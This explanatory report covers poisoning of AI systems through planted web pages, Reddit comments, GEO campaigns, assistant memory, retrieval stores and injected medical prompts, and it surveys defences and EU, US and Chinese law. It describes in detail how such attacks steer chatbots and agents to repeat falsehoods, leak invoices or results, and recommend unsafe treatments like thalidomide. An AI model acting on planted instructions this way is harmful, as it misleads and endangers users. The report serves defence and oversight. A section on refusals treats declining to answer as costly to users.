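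Hardly anyone reads these articles, so researchers have looked for another purpose. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the likely aim was to influence language models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". heise online's *Poisoning training data* says the network targets both training data and live search. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, citing a study from Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, says a related Russian group, Storm-1516, may benefit from chatbots only incidentally.

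Most of the evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and tests chatbots on false claims. Meduza (2025) reported NewsGuard's first audit of the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered false claims in the news more broadly. For the July 2026 experiment with NPR, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The researchers asked six chatbots about each story twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?").

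Other tests found less. NDR looked for citations of the network, and the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi tried seven well-known false stories about the war in Ukraine.

| Test | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025, from Meduza | False stories the Pravda network had spread | Repeating the story | 33% of answers |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
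| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories from three states, each asked two ways | Failing to debunk it fully | About 25% |
| NDR, from Centrum.cz | 30 queries | Citing the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |
| Samokhodskyi, 2025, from Centrum.cz | Seven false stories about Ukraine | Treating a fact as one of two opinions | 5–19% in four Western models |

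These results contradict each other less than they seem to. NewsGuard asks chatbots directly about falsehoods that are already spreading, so its percentages apply to people checking a rumour they have heard, not to chatbot answers in general. Google made this objection to NPR, calling the questions "rare". If one question in 10,000 concerned a planted story and the chatbot got a quarter of those wrong, only one answer in 40,000 would be affected, but a service that answers a billion questions a day would still give 25,000 such answers daily.

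NDR used yet another measure, the number of citations. A chatbot can cite a Pravda page to debunk it, or repeat a Pravda story it found elsewhere. NDR's journalists warn that the network also works through Wikipedia. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then cited Pravda posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*.

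For comparison, NPR checked the same questions on ordinary search engines in July 2026, counting a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Chatbots cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines listed them.

Data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover, explain much of this better than the volume of articles does. In a working paper that NPR describes, the political scientist Morgan Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A dozen articles about an obscure Moldovan politician could therefore be enough to change a chatbot's answers, while three million about subjects that real newspapers cover well may have little effect.

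### The first day of a rumour

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online falsely accusing James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day.

NewsGuard found that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) repeated the accusation almost 24 hours after it appeared. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter, so the links would have falsely reassured a user who didn't open them.

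Google told AFP, the French news agency, that its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked, and that Copilot later identified the claim as fabricated. AFP's test partly supports both companies, because by the time it ran, the tools were citing professional fact-checkers. But someone who asked on the first day and voted early would have voted without seeing the correction.

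### One comment on a popular page

An attacker can plant text without owning a website. On many subjects, AI systems keep returning to the same discussion threads, where anyone can add a comment. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how one such comment could affect "deep-research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources.

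The researchers never posted anything on Reddit. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to three open systems and added about 13 words promoting something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. They tried this with 176 questions on 11 topics, altering the one user-written page that came up most often for each topic. If E means that the search returns the altered page and M that the report names the invented thing, then

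P(M) = P(E) × P(M given E)

Co-STORM was the most susceptible system once a search returned the altered page. That happened 60.6% of the time, and 50.6% of the resulting reports named the invented thing, or about 31% of all its reports. The other two systems reached 37% and 22%. According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the planted text 38–51% of the time, but that range is the share that named the invented thing when the search had returned the altered page.

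Adding words directly to the snippet helps the attacker, since a real search engine might show a different part of the page. The researchers therefore also added a longer text, about 130 words, to the end of whole Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of everything the systems read, yet 18–31% of the reports named the invented thing.

The effect varied widely by subject. When a search returned the altered page, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. For two groups of questions about dietary supplements, searches rarely returned the altered page, probably because health authorities' sites dominated the results. In a separate test with 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and unapproved substances, 10% of reports recommended a compound that doesn't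 exist.

All the reports came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared. The researchers could only observe which sources commercial agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's deep-research agent but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, so the risk may differ greatly between companies. The study also didn't test how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderators.

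Moderators of some forums told the team they were already seeing such comments and had changed their rules. Reddit said it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove they are human, according to *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026). The joke posts on r/poison about Donald Trump's death show that members' posts can end up in AI answers even when the members have no commercial motive.

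### Tailored answers for investors

Companies have also begun paying to shape the answers chatbots give investors. A GEO executive told Caixin that listed companies meet with public relations firms and GEO vendors before publishing their earnings. The vendors check the chatbots' current answers, then place articles on sites the chatbots tend to draw on. Some clients want to bury bad news about themselves, and others want to spread it about a competitor. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter.

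Vendors guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask a chatbot about a company's earnings will see the tailored, favourable version. Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate this figure because it is a sales promise. But an investor who buys shares because of such an answer could lose money and never learn why the answer was so favourable.

Caixin also cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment concerned training and has little bearing on this trade. When a chatbot searches the web, a vendor might need far fewer than 250 pages, as the dozen or so articles about the Apollo-9 show.

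### Where honest GEO ends

Generative engine optimization (GEO) can be honest. A clinic that wants chatbots to give its correct opening hours can put them in plain text, answer common questions on its website and let AI companies' crawlers copy the pages. Research summarised by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that quotations, statistics and cited sources affect whether an AI system uses a page. If the clinic adds real statistics for this reason, its human readers benefit too.

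The operator of the 37 election sites used many of the same methods. The operator let a long list of AI crawlers access the sites, provided a plain-text index for them, and formatted many articles as questions and answers. The articles linked to voting records and mainstream news. So honest GEO can't be distinguished from deception by its techniques or by the accuracy of its facts.

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots, but that pretending to be a news outlet is unacceptable. She suggested disclosing who funds the sites, or at least that they are connected. Her suggestion gives a practical test of whether a page would have the same effect if it named who paid for it. The clinic's opening hours would pass, but the Kalamazoo Beacon would fail because voters would then read it as a campaign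 leaflet.

Every claim about the Apollo-9 was false. The case of a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao is harder to judge, because its boilers exist and may even be good. According to The Straits Times, the company bought a six-month generative engine optimization (GEO) package, and thousands of accounts posted AI-written articles that put it at the top of chatbots' lists of recommended boilers. This was deceptive because it made one company's paid promotion look like recommendations from thousands of independent sources. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, regards such work as "stealth advertising" because readers are not told that it is an advertisement.

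Governments also plant web pages to change chatbot answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. According to a researcher cited in the article, an advertising firm working for the Israeli government built the site. The article also claims, without offering evidence, that AI companies permanently keep whatever a chatbot reads and add it to their training data.

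### What operators can do, and who bears the cost

A hospital can avoid nearly all planted pages by keeping its chatbot off the open web, but then the chatbot can't tell patients about a new local support group. A general chatbot has to search the open web, and each of its defences against planted pages puts some honest publishers at a disadvantage.

A chatbot operator can favour sites with a good record and block known offenders. Song Xiangqing, of a Chinese trade association, has proposed an official "white list" of trusted sources. *TildeOpen LLM*'s developers removed the Pravda network from their training data and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics more strictly, because Russian law suppresses competing views. The stricter filter could also remove work by independent Russian writers on those topics.

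A new publisher has no record, so any ranking by reputation puts it behind older sites. Travel Lemming, a small travel website, says it lost more than 95% of its Google search traffic after ranking changes in 2023 and 2024, with no way to appeal. Travel Lemming is an interested party, and a site can lose readers for many reasons. One company's ranking decision may also affect other companies' chatbots. GSQI's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*, a search consultant's case study, describes how Google removed a site's mass-produced local news from its search results and ChatGPT's citations of the site then fell sharply. This was good for readers, but a site removed by mistake would presumably also lose both its search traffic and its chatbot citations.

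Business deals may also distort chatbots' choice of sources. A reporter for Poynter (2024) spent a day searching ChatGPT for information about the 2024 election and examined the first 100 links it gave. Only 32 led to sources without a licensing deal with OpenAI. The links came from one person's searches two years ago, and outlets with deals tend to be large ones that any ranking would favour.

Blocking every site with user-written content is the crudest form of ranking. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider the blocking a real loss, because an automated score may not reflect the absence of ordinary people's experience. For example, former customers may give better advice on cancelling a broadband contract than the company does.

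Developers could design a chatbot to state a claim as fact only if at least two unconnected sources support it, much as they can screen training data by checking whether sites agree. A single Reddit comment would not be enough. But this rule would also delay accurate reports from whoever publishes first. If a town's only newspaper discovers that the water is contaminated, the chatbot would treat the story as unconfirmed until a larger outlet repeated it, and residents might keep drinking the water.

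**Detecting linked sites.** Agreement between two sources means little if the same person runs both. One operator's network could feature a House candidate on a fake local paper, an opinion site, several round-up sites and a site about the state. All 37 sites were registered on September 15, 36 of them within eight minutes, and the ten fake papers at first shared the same description. A program could use such signs to count the whole network as one source.

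An operator who knows about these checks can register the sites over several months and vary the text, but the network then takes longer and costs more to build. Honest businesses can show the same signs. A company that opens 12 genuine local news sites in an afternoon, using one template, would look much like the election network. It would be fair to count its sites as one source, but unfair to block them.

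Judging pages by their text is less promising. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested filters that look for unnatural language and found that the planted comments were slightly more fluent than real ones, so a filter that removed the strangest text would mostly delete real comments. Having a language model check every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, an expense that Google could bear more easily than a small chatbot company could.

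**Declining to answer.** When sources are thin, a chatbot can say that it doesn't know. In NewsGuard's audits, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share they answered by repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. Headlines reported the rise in falsehoods, but the same figures imply that the share answered without the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) says that declining less often made chatbots more useful for some questions and worse for others.

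Refusals affect some people more than others. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, chatbots failed to answer 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish and 14% of the same questions asked in English. Little-known candidates and new businesses are the most likely to have few sources, so a strict rule would hide them from people who rely on chatbots.

A warning is often better than a refusal if it comes at the start of the answer. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. Its answer expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph. A chatbot that began with "I found only one source for this, and I can't confirm it" would protect the user without hiding a small publisher's work.

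Honest publishers can also fill gaps in the information online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in its first five months of testing chatbots on false claims. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, but others kept giving the wrong answer. A hospital could similarly publish clear pages about its services before anyone else publishes false ones.

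## Protecting assistant memory and private document stores

A chatbot that never searches the open web can still read false text in its organisation's files or in its saved memories. At the imaginary hospital, any of 340 employees can change most documents on the shared drive, and the chatbot saves facts about patients without anyone checking them.

### How assistants save and look up information

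An assistant's memory is usually a collection of short notes stored outside the model. When a session ends, software turns parts of it into notes. At the start of a later session, the software finds notes that seem relevant to the user's request and gives them to the model with the request, so a note can change an answer months after it was saved.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways an assistant comes to save a note. The user, or a document the assistant is reading, may tell it to remember something. The developer may have given it a standing instruction to save whatever seems important. The software may summarize a long conversation when it runs out of room. Some agents also turn a finished task into a saved procedure, and a bad procedure is especially dangerous because the agent will follow it whenever a similar task comes up.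 Users may never notice that a note has been saved unless they asked for it themselves.

An organisation's assistant looks up internal documents much as a chatbot picks passages from web pages. When an employee asks a question, the software retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning, often five or ten, and the model bases its answer on them whether or not they are true.

### Why one bad entry affects many answers

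*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims a user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the false preference could also leak every later invoice, long after the user has forgotten the email.

The researchers tested five memory systems by adding false instructions to one item that an agent read in its first session, then letting it carry on with ordinary tasks. In A-MEM, which searches stored notes on past sessions, the instructions came up in 89.8% of later tasks. The agent acted on them in 23.4% of those tasks, or 21.0% of all later tasks. In Graphiti, which looks up relationships between people and things, the instructions came up in 33.4% of later tasks, and the agent acted on them in 7.8% of all later tasks. At these rates, one poisoned email would lead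 to about eight harmful actions over 40 later tasks in A-MEM and three in Graphiti. After the researchers used an AI model to improve the false instructions for each system, agents acted on them in 9% to 46% of all later tasks, depending on the system.

The poison also spread. An agent that acts on a false note may record what it did, creating a second false note. Even before the researchers improved it, 18–40% of the later tasks in which the poison came up involved such new notes or older notes that the system had rewritten.

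Assistants that save almost everything are easy to poison. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five kinds of assistant with emails containing hidden false information. The assistants saved it about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Dash and colleagues got false notes into the memory of two other agents only about half the time. They found that the agent that saved and looked up notes more readily was easier to poison.

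Legitimate notes already saved in an assistant's memory offer some protection against poisoning. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied a health-records assistant whose memory all the staff share. The attack was designed to make it return one patient's records when someone asked about another. With an empty memory and GPT-4o-mini as the model, the attack worked 62% of the time. With six legitimate notes already saved, two of them about the patient, it worked 6.7% of the time. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

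The protection weakened when the assistant looked up more notes at once. The attack's success rate rose from 6% with three notes to 38% with ten, because the false notes ranked below the genuine ones and appeared only in longer lists.

Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary conversations stored in memory offer some protection. In a test that mixed four kinds of work, they first filled each memory with about 50 such conversations. The agents then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and every system did better than it had without the conversations. But in the worst system, 45% of runs still included at least one harmful action. Assistants that are newly installed or have little stored about a particular patient are probably at the greatest risk.

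### Fifty attempts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence of memory poisoning comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of AI-related links that its researchers had seen in email over 60 days. The researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memory of people's assistants. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

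The companies hid the attempts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a good source. Website owners could easily add such buttons with free software.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. The count may also miss many attempts, because it covers only links in email and most such buttons are probably on web pages.

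The study also describes hypothetical cases in which a business owner loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency and a parent's assistant leaves out the dangers of an online game. A more immediate concern is that many of the companies' websites have comment sections. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust strangers' comments on it.

Microsoft suggests that the practice is already widespread. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia argues in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from security researchers. Both could be right, since Microsoft found marketers using it rather than thieves. The marketers may not consider this an attack, even though users never agreed to it.

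### Five false texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on poisoned document stores in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a false answer to each, and added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The AI system using the collection gave the chosen false answer 97% of the time, even though the method didn't require access to the stored passages or the search software. Across three collections and eight models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

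"Five among millions" is a misleading description of what the model read. The system retrieved only five passages for each question, and about 96% of them were false ones the researchers had added, so the model seldom saw a correct passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Its success fell when the system retrieved more than five passages, because the extra ones were honest. (Looking up more notes had the opposite effect on the health-records assistant, where the honest notes ranked first.)

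The first defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording each question before the search cut its success rate only from 97% to 87%, and removing exact duplicates didn't change it. A filter based on perplexity couldn't flag the false texts without also flagging many real ones.

Later attacks needed only one false document. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four systems that all used GPT-5-mini against a document that made the correct sources look outdated. Korn also tested a simple false document that lacked this trick and could represent an honest mistake, such as an old price list.

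| System | What it reads | Misled by the persuasive document | Misled by the simple one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ten passages, once | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated search | Ten passages per search, with as many searches as it chooses | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | Ten passages, each assigned to a separate copy of the model | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Wide reading | About 2,600 passages on the subject | 24.4% | 16.1% |

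These figures cover only questions that each system answered correctly without the poison and for which it retrieved the false document. The debate system gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even when nothing was poisoned. Korn couldn't tell whether wide reading worked better because the system compared sources more carefully or because unpoisoned passages vastly outnumbered the false one.

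Reading many documents may not help a hospital's AI model as much as it helps one that uses Wikipedia. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, and the model may also have learned it in training. But the correct dose on a hospital's own dosing sheet may appear nowhere else. In that case, if someone changes the sheet, reading 2,600 other documents won't reveal the error.

Other defences check the retrieved documents before the model answers. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters, the last of which uses a language model to check whether the evidence is consistent. When the attacker knew how the system worked, adding this filter cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%. It also added 16–19 seconds to each answer, which might be acceptable for a written report but not for a nurse checking a dose in an emergency.

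*RAGuard* (2026) reports that its poisoning attack succeeded only about 1% of the time against keyword search, even when poisoned texts made up 30% of the collection. But the paper didn't test keyword search against PoisonedRAG, whose false texts repeat the wording of the question, so a keyword search would probably find them. RAGuard also has the model answer again with each retrieved document left out in turn, to see which ones the answer depends on. A correct answer can also depend on a single document, though, as it would with the dosing sheet.

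*RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that a filter that judges only how a document reads relies on something the attacker controls. Counting the authorities a document cites is no safer, since *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack in which one false document cites several supposedly independent authorities. Unlike a web search engine, the hospital can decide who writes to its document store. Requiring a second employee to approve each changed dosing sheet would probably protect the store better than any of these filters.

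### False text in medical conversations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested what happens once false medical text reaches a model. The study used 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. In half of them, software secretly added text to the patient's message to make the chatbot recommend an unsafe treatment. Some of the added text cited invented clinical research. One scenario promoted thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

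The often-quoted success rate of 94.4% applies only to the 108 conversations with added text, 102 of which produced unsafe advice. Four of the 108 control conversations also produced unsafe advice. In 69% of the conversations with added text, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later.

The study tested prompt injection into the user's own message, not into a saved memory or a stored document. A model may give more weight to an instruction in the current message than to an old note, so a hospital can't use the study to estimate how often a poisoned note would succeed. The attacker would also need something like a malicious browser extension, which might be able to change the chatbot's displayed answer without manipulating the model.

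The main test used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were already old when the study appeared. The researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the attack worked in 14 of the 15 attempts. Newer models have since replaced those too. No real patients took part, and no clinician reviewed the advice as it was given.

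One of the paper's breakdowns also appears to contain an error. It gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous treatments, based on 36 conversations. But the paper lists five scenarios at that level, each tested three times on three models, which would make 45 conversations. The overall figure of 102 out of 108 doesn't depend on this breakdown.

### Protecting a clinic's memory, step by step

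In June 2026 Microsoft published five principles for safe AI memory, which a clinic could turn into a six-step procedure. Microsoft doesn't report how well the principles work, so it helps to try them on an example.

Suppose a stranger pretending to be a clinic's laboratory emails the clinic to say that the on-call doctor has a new email address for urgent results. A receptionist asks the clinic's AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and the assistant also saves the new address. Three weeks later, a nurse asks the assistant to forward a dangerously high potassium result to the on-call doctor.

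The clinic's first safeguard is to check the user's intent before the assistant saves anything. The receptionist asked only for a summary, so saving an address goes beyond the request. Microsoft says Copilot checks for this kind of mismatch when it saves a memory. The false address could still get through if the receptionist believed the email and told the assistant to update its records. A "Summarize with AI" link is also hard to catch, because the instruction to remember looks as if the user typed it. Showing users the exact note before saving it would help with the link, but not if the receptionist believed the address was correct.

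Dash and colleagues point out that many defences against prompt injection look for commands, and a sentence that merely states a new address doesn't contain one. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that existing checks made when information is saved are much less effective against indirect attacks. The clinic therefore can't rely on the first step alone.

Next, the assistant should record the source of each note, here an email from outside the clinic. The clinic could then forbid outside emails from changing contact details. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal to store the source with each memory and hold contradictory entries until the user confirms them. The check for contradictions would catch the new address only if the old one was already in memory. An attacker who had taken over the laboratory's real email account could pass as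 a trusted source. If the software later condenses the email into a weekly summary without copying the source, nobody will know that the address came from outside.

The third step is to enforce access rules outside the model. Ordinary software should control who can write to the clinic's shared memory and where patients' results can go, because a model may not reliably follow its instructions. If the email program sends results only to addresses in the staff directory, it will block the nurse's message regardless of what the assistant has saved. This is the strongest protection in the example because it works even if everyone believes the email. It would fail if the attacker had also fooled the person who maintains the directory, or if the nurse copied the address and sent the result from a personal account.

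The assistant should check a note again before using it. It could compare the three-week-old address with the staff directory and ask the nurse about any difference. Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy for saving notes with a second check when the assistants looked them up. They report that this greatly reduced the success of their attack while the assistants remained useful.

The second check needs different evidence from the first. In the clinic, checking the address against the email it came from would not help. Sunil and colleagues gave each new note a trust score and used the same score again at retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 notes it evaluated, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 notes with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. Because the score was reused, all 54 would have passed the second check too.

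The fifth step is to log every change to memory and every answer that uses a saved note. A log won't stop the first result from going to a stranger, but it can limit the damage. If the doctor asks the next morning why no result arrived, staff can trace the address to the email and find any other results that went there. But if the doctor wasn't expecting a result, nobody may think to look at the log. Microsoft says Copilot already records memory updates in the organisation's logs, but that tracing how a memory influenced later answers is still a goal.

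Finally, staff must be able to delete the false note and any notes derived from it. After the first misdirected message, the assistant may have saved a second note saying that it sent an urgent result to the new address. If staff delete only the original, the assistant could pick up the address again from the second note. A search by source would find both if the software copied the first note's source to the second. Clearing the whole memory is more certain to work, but it would also erase accurate notes, such as a record of a patient's penicillin allergy, and make the assistant easier to poison next time.

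## What institutions owe people and what users can check

Clinic staff can trace a misdirected test result if they have a log. Someone harmed by a poisoned system usually sees only the outcome, such as a refused loan or a wrong dose, and has to get any other information from the institution that used the system.

### What a refused borrower can find out

Suppose a poisoned model gives a mortgage applicant too low a score, and the bank's letter says the applicant's debts are too high. If a computer made the decision alone, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic involved and to a review by a person. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers credit scoring but not AI in medical devices, so a patient may have to rely on their own records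 and the hospital's willingness to answer questions.

Neither right is likely to reveal poisoning. The bank could truthfully reply that debt counted heavily in the score, without knowing that someone had corrupted the records the model learned from. The applicant can still ask which version of the model scored them and whether an earlier version would have given the same result. They can also complain to a regulator, who can compare many refusals.

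Even a clear pattern may not prove one person's case. Suppose a clean model refuses 20% of applicants from one district and the poisoned model refuses 30%. Of every 30 people refused, 20 would have been refused anyway, so there is a one in three chance that poisoning caused any particular refusal. A court that asks whether poisoning more likely than not caused the refusal would reject every claim, even though the bank wrongly refused one in ten of the district's applicants. If the bank kept a clean version of the model, it could settle each case by running the old application through that version.

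### Whom people can hold responsible

Usually nobody knows who the attacker was, so an injured person has to claim against the institution or the company that supplied the system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for patients. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and weak security can make it defective. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a hacker exploited the weakness.

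A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the manufacturer then fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that the same presumption applies if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

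The refused borrower gains much less because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and corrupted data, but not a refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) describes what remains as a complex, case-by-case analysis under national law of what went wrong and who should be held responsible.

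The directive also doesn't cover most systems now in use, because it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) states. An older product may be covered if it is substantially modified later. Each member state has to pass its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and on December 4 Matheson reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed similar rules for software in October 2026, but it expects to finish its report no earlier than late 2027.

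### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is probably not high-risk, even when someone asks it about a headache.

The European Commission's page *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, shows that developers must manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and any gaps or biases in it. The page's summary says the data must be free of errors, but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible". Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but an investigator looking for poisoned data would need the same information.

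Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these security rules. Article 15 doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand, and its reference to unauthorised third parties arguably doesn't cover a dishonest labeller whom the developer hired.

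These duties were due to start in August 2026 for credit scoring and August 2027 for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed.

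The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without complying, and would presumably argue that retraining it on new data doesn't change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

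Since August 2025, companies behind general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training, though they have until August 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025. The imaginary hospital could use such a summary to fill in part of the "unknown" row in its inventory. It would learn what kinds of sites the text came from, but probably not who wrote the pages.

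### Reporting an incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause.

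For AI in medical devices, this reporting procedure applies only to violations of fundamental rights, because separate device rules cover injuries. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to the organisation using the system.

The European Commission presents the reports as a way to detect risks early. But in a poisoning case, the time limit for reporting may not start until somebody notices the problem, months after the first wrong answer. Article 73 also does not require anyone to tell the people affected.

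It's also unclear how much the article requires today. The postponement didn't cover Articles 73 and 86, which formally took effect in August 2026, but both concern only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply yet, and the exemption for older systems seems to cover the whole Act. The Commission hadn't published its final guidance on reporting when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared.

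### What US law covers

A borrower who is refused a loan in the US can get the lender's specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the borrower see the report and dispute errors in it. Neither law gives the borrower access to the training data behind a lender's AI model. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include planting fake reviews for chatbots to find. A patient injured because of an AI system's error depends mostly on state law about negligence and defective products.

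The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI sold as a medical device, and the health privacy law HIPAA protects patients' records. But Abtahi and colleagues found that regulators rarely require tests of whether medical AI can withstand a deliberate attack. A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring the NSA's guidance on securing AI data.

### China after the March broadcast

After Chinese state television showed chatbots recommending the invented Apollo-9 wristband, regulators warned that poisoning could become a serious risk to consumers. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a post from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, says that most authorities and commentators think existing laws already cover such schemes. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisers to label their ads. Another law covers manipulated reputations, and rules from 2023 make chatbot providers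 responsible for truthful output.

GALA describes a rapid official response, but part of it came before the broadcast. China's annual political meetings took up a national AI law in early March, and proposals to rate the credibility of GEO firms also date from early in the year. After the same programme exposed abuses in online advertising a decade ago, China ran enforcement campaigns for several years and revised its Advertising Law, so GALA predicts that enforcement will follow this time too. That forecast is reasonable, but GALA names no company that regulators have punished over GEO.

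The China Media Project argues that official concern about "AI poisoning" also serves political control. Four days before the broadcast, a senior political adviser warned in the *People's Daily* about both "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with supposed Western hostility. The Ministry of State Security had earlier warned about models biased towards Western perspectives. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, lists threats to "political security" alongside misleading product recommendations.

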